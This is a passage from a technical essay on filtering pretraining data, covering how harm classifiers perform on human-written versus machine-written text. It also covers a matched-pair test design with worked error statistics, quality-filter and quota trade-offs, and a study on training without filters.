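Getting enough harmful examples is difficult. Many current models refuse to write them, and random samples of web pages would contain few. Generated examples may also be too uniform. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs*, used modified Llama 3 and Qwen models to write toxic versions of neutral sentences, then trained other models to turn toxic text into neutral text. Those models scored up to 30% worse than models trained on human examples, because the generated text repeated a small set of insults. Classifying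 text is a different task, but the result is a reason to supplement human examples with machine-written ones rather than replace them.

Developers also need to report errors separately for human and machine-written text. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), GPT-3 wrote 40% of the test texts, and toxicity classifiers were 20% more accurate on those than on human text. If that means 20 percentage points and applies to the best classifier, which was 79% accurate overall, then that classifier was about 91% accurate on GPT-3's text and 71% on human text. They should also separate results by source model, since Perspective's false alarms differed so much between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Shen and colleagues add that a detector can perform differently on human and machine-written text even when both are about the same group.

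To find out whether authorship itself causes a gap, a developer needs a matched test, which could work as follows:

1. Choose a harmful claim, such as the one that people with type 1 diabetes can stop insulin during a fast, and a harmless counterpart that warns against it.
2. For each, prepare a human-written page and a machine-written page with the same length, format and degree of openness. Include a third version that a human editor has put into the machine-written page's style.
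3. Have people who don't know the authors label each page for harm and subtlety, and drop any set whose versions get different labels.
4. Run the complete pages through the filter at the threshold used in production.

If the filter misses the machine-written page and the human-edited page equally often, but catches the plain human one, style is the likely cause. *BAID* contains 208,166 pairs of human-written and machine-written texts, which shows that the generation step is feasible at scale. Basu and colleagues kept a pair only if an embedding model rated the two texts as similar enough in meaning. People would also have to check pairs used to test harm filters, because a page that says to stop insulin and one that says never to stop it could easily get similar embeddings.

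Pairing makes the test more precise. Suppose that there are 500 harmful pairs. The filter misses both pages in 100 of them, only the machine-written page in 90, and only the human-written page in 40. The miss rates are 38% and 28%, and the gap is:

(90 − 40) / 500 = 10 percentage points

Its 95% interval runs from about 5.6 to 14.4 points. If five models had each written 100 of the machine-written pages, the interval for one model with the same rates would run from about 0 to 20 points. Reporting results for each source model therefore takes many more pairs, and the developer has to add more whenever an important new model appears.

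### Changing the quality filter

To keep a quality classifier from rewarding machine authorship, a developer can replace machine-written examples of good text with human-written ones. This might lower benchmark scores, since DCLM's developers found that their partly machine-written examples worked best. It also wouldn't remove a preference for encyclopedic style, which FineWeb-Edu's classifier showed even though it learned from ordinary web pages. Including machine-written text among both the good and the bad examples would address authorship more directly.

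Diversity quotas limit how much the classifier can change the mix of page types. Suppose forum posts make up 20% of a crawl, and a filter keeps 10% of all pages but only 4% of forum posts. Forum posts then fall to 8% of the corpus. Ranking them separately and keeping the top 10% restores their share to 20%, but the filter can then keep only 10% of other pages instead of 11.5%, so lower-scoring forum posts replace higher-scoring pages of other kinds. A quota also doesn't affect which pages the classifier picks within a category, so the classifier could still prefer machine-written forum posts.

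Filtering for quality doesn't have to reduce variety. In experiments on medical text, *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) found that adding more machine-written data didn't stop the decline over repeated training. A filter that removed degraded samples led to somewhat more varied output than adding samples at random.

The simplest way to get reliably human examples is to take them from crawls before 2022, but such a set becomes outdated. Visokay and colleagues found that pages of 300 words or more rose from 49% of their sample in 2019 to 54% in 2026, so even the typical length of a page has changed, and subjects change more. If the good examples are all old and the ordinary web examples are new, a classifier may learn to treat any mention of recent events as a sign of poor quality. Using old pages for both sets avoids this, but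 the classifier then learns nothing about new subjects or about habits that language models have since made common. Adding recent pages would keep the set current, but someone would have to verify that people wrote them. *SynthSentry* also depends on a reference sample of older text, so it will need the same updating.

### Filtering less

A developer could also drop the quality filter. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* tested this on random samples of Common Crawl. The researchers filtered the smallest sample, about 670 million tokens, in five ways. A rule that required common English words kept 50% of the text, a rule against repetitive text 45%, a language filter 28%, the combined rules of a corpus called RefinedWeb 13%, and DCLM's full pipeline 2.1%. The researchers then trained models of different sizes on each filtered version, repeating the text many times, for as long as more training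 helped.

Small models did better when trained on filtered text. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually had the lowest error in predicting new text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia when trained on the unfiltered text. Larger models even benefited from extra pages whose words the researchers had shuffled, perhaps because related words still appeared together.

The comparison favours unfiltered text in one respect, because DCLM's pipeline left only about 14 million tokens, which had to be repeated many times in training. A developer with unused crawl data could filter more of it instead of repeating pages. The result therefore applies mainly to developers with enough computing power to use up the available text.

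Few developers are close to that point. The researchers estimated that training on the whole pre-2023 crawl of 240 trillion tokens would take about 10³⁰ computing operations to beat training on a version filtered with RefinedWeb's rules. That is roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs. They cite a forecast that runs will reach 10²⁹ operations by 2030. But their largest sample had 10 billion tokens, so the 10³⁰ estimate extends the trend to a pool 24,000 times as large.

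The data also predate most machine-written text, and the researchers say it is unclear whether more such text would do harm. They do expect harm from pages that look like good text but contain false statements. Such pages seemed rare in their crawl. For each exam question on medical genetics, a language model found an average of 2.80 documents that supported the right answer and 0.23 that contradicted it. Machine-written pages with mistakes like the one about insulin could worsen that ratio, and an unfiltered corpus would include them all.

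Prediction error and benchmark scores don't measure safety either. The paper did not test whether models trained on unfiltered text produce more hateful text or give more help with weapons. A developer who drops the quality filter can still keep a harm filter, but it would have to screen roughly 50 times as much text, because DCLM's pipeline keeps only about one token in fifty. Even a low error rate would then let through many more harmful pages.
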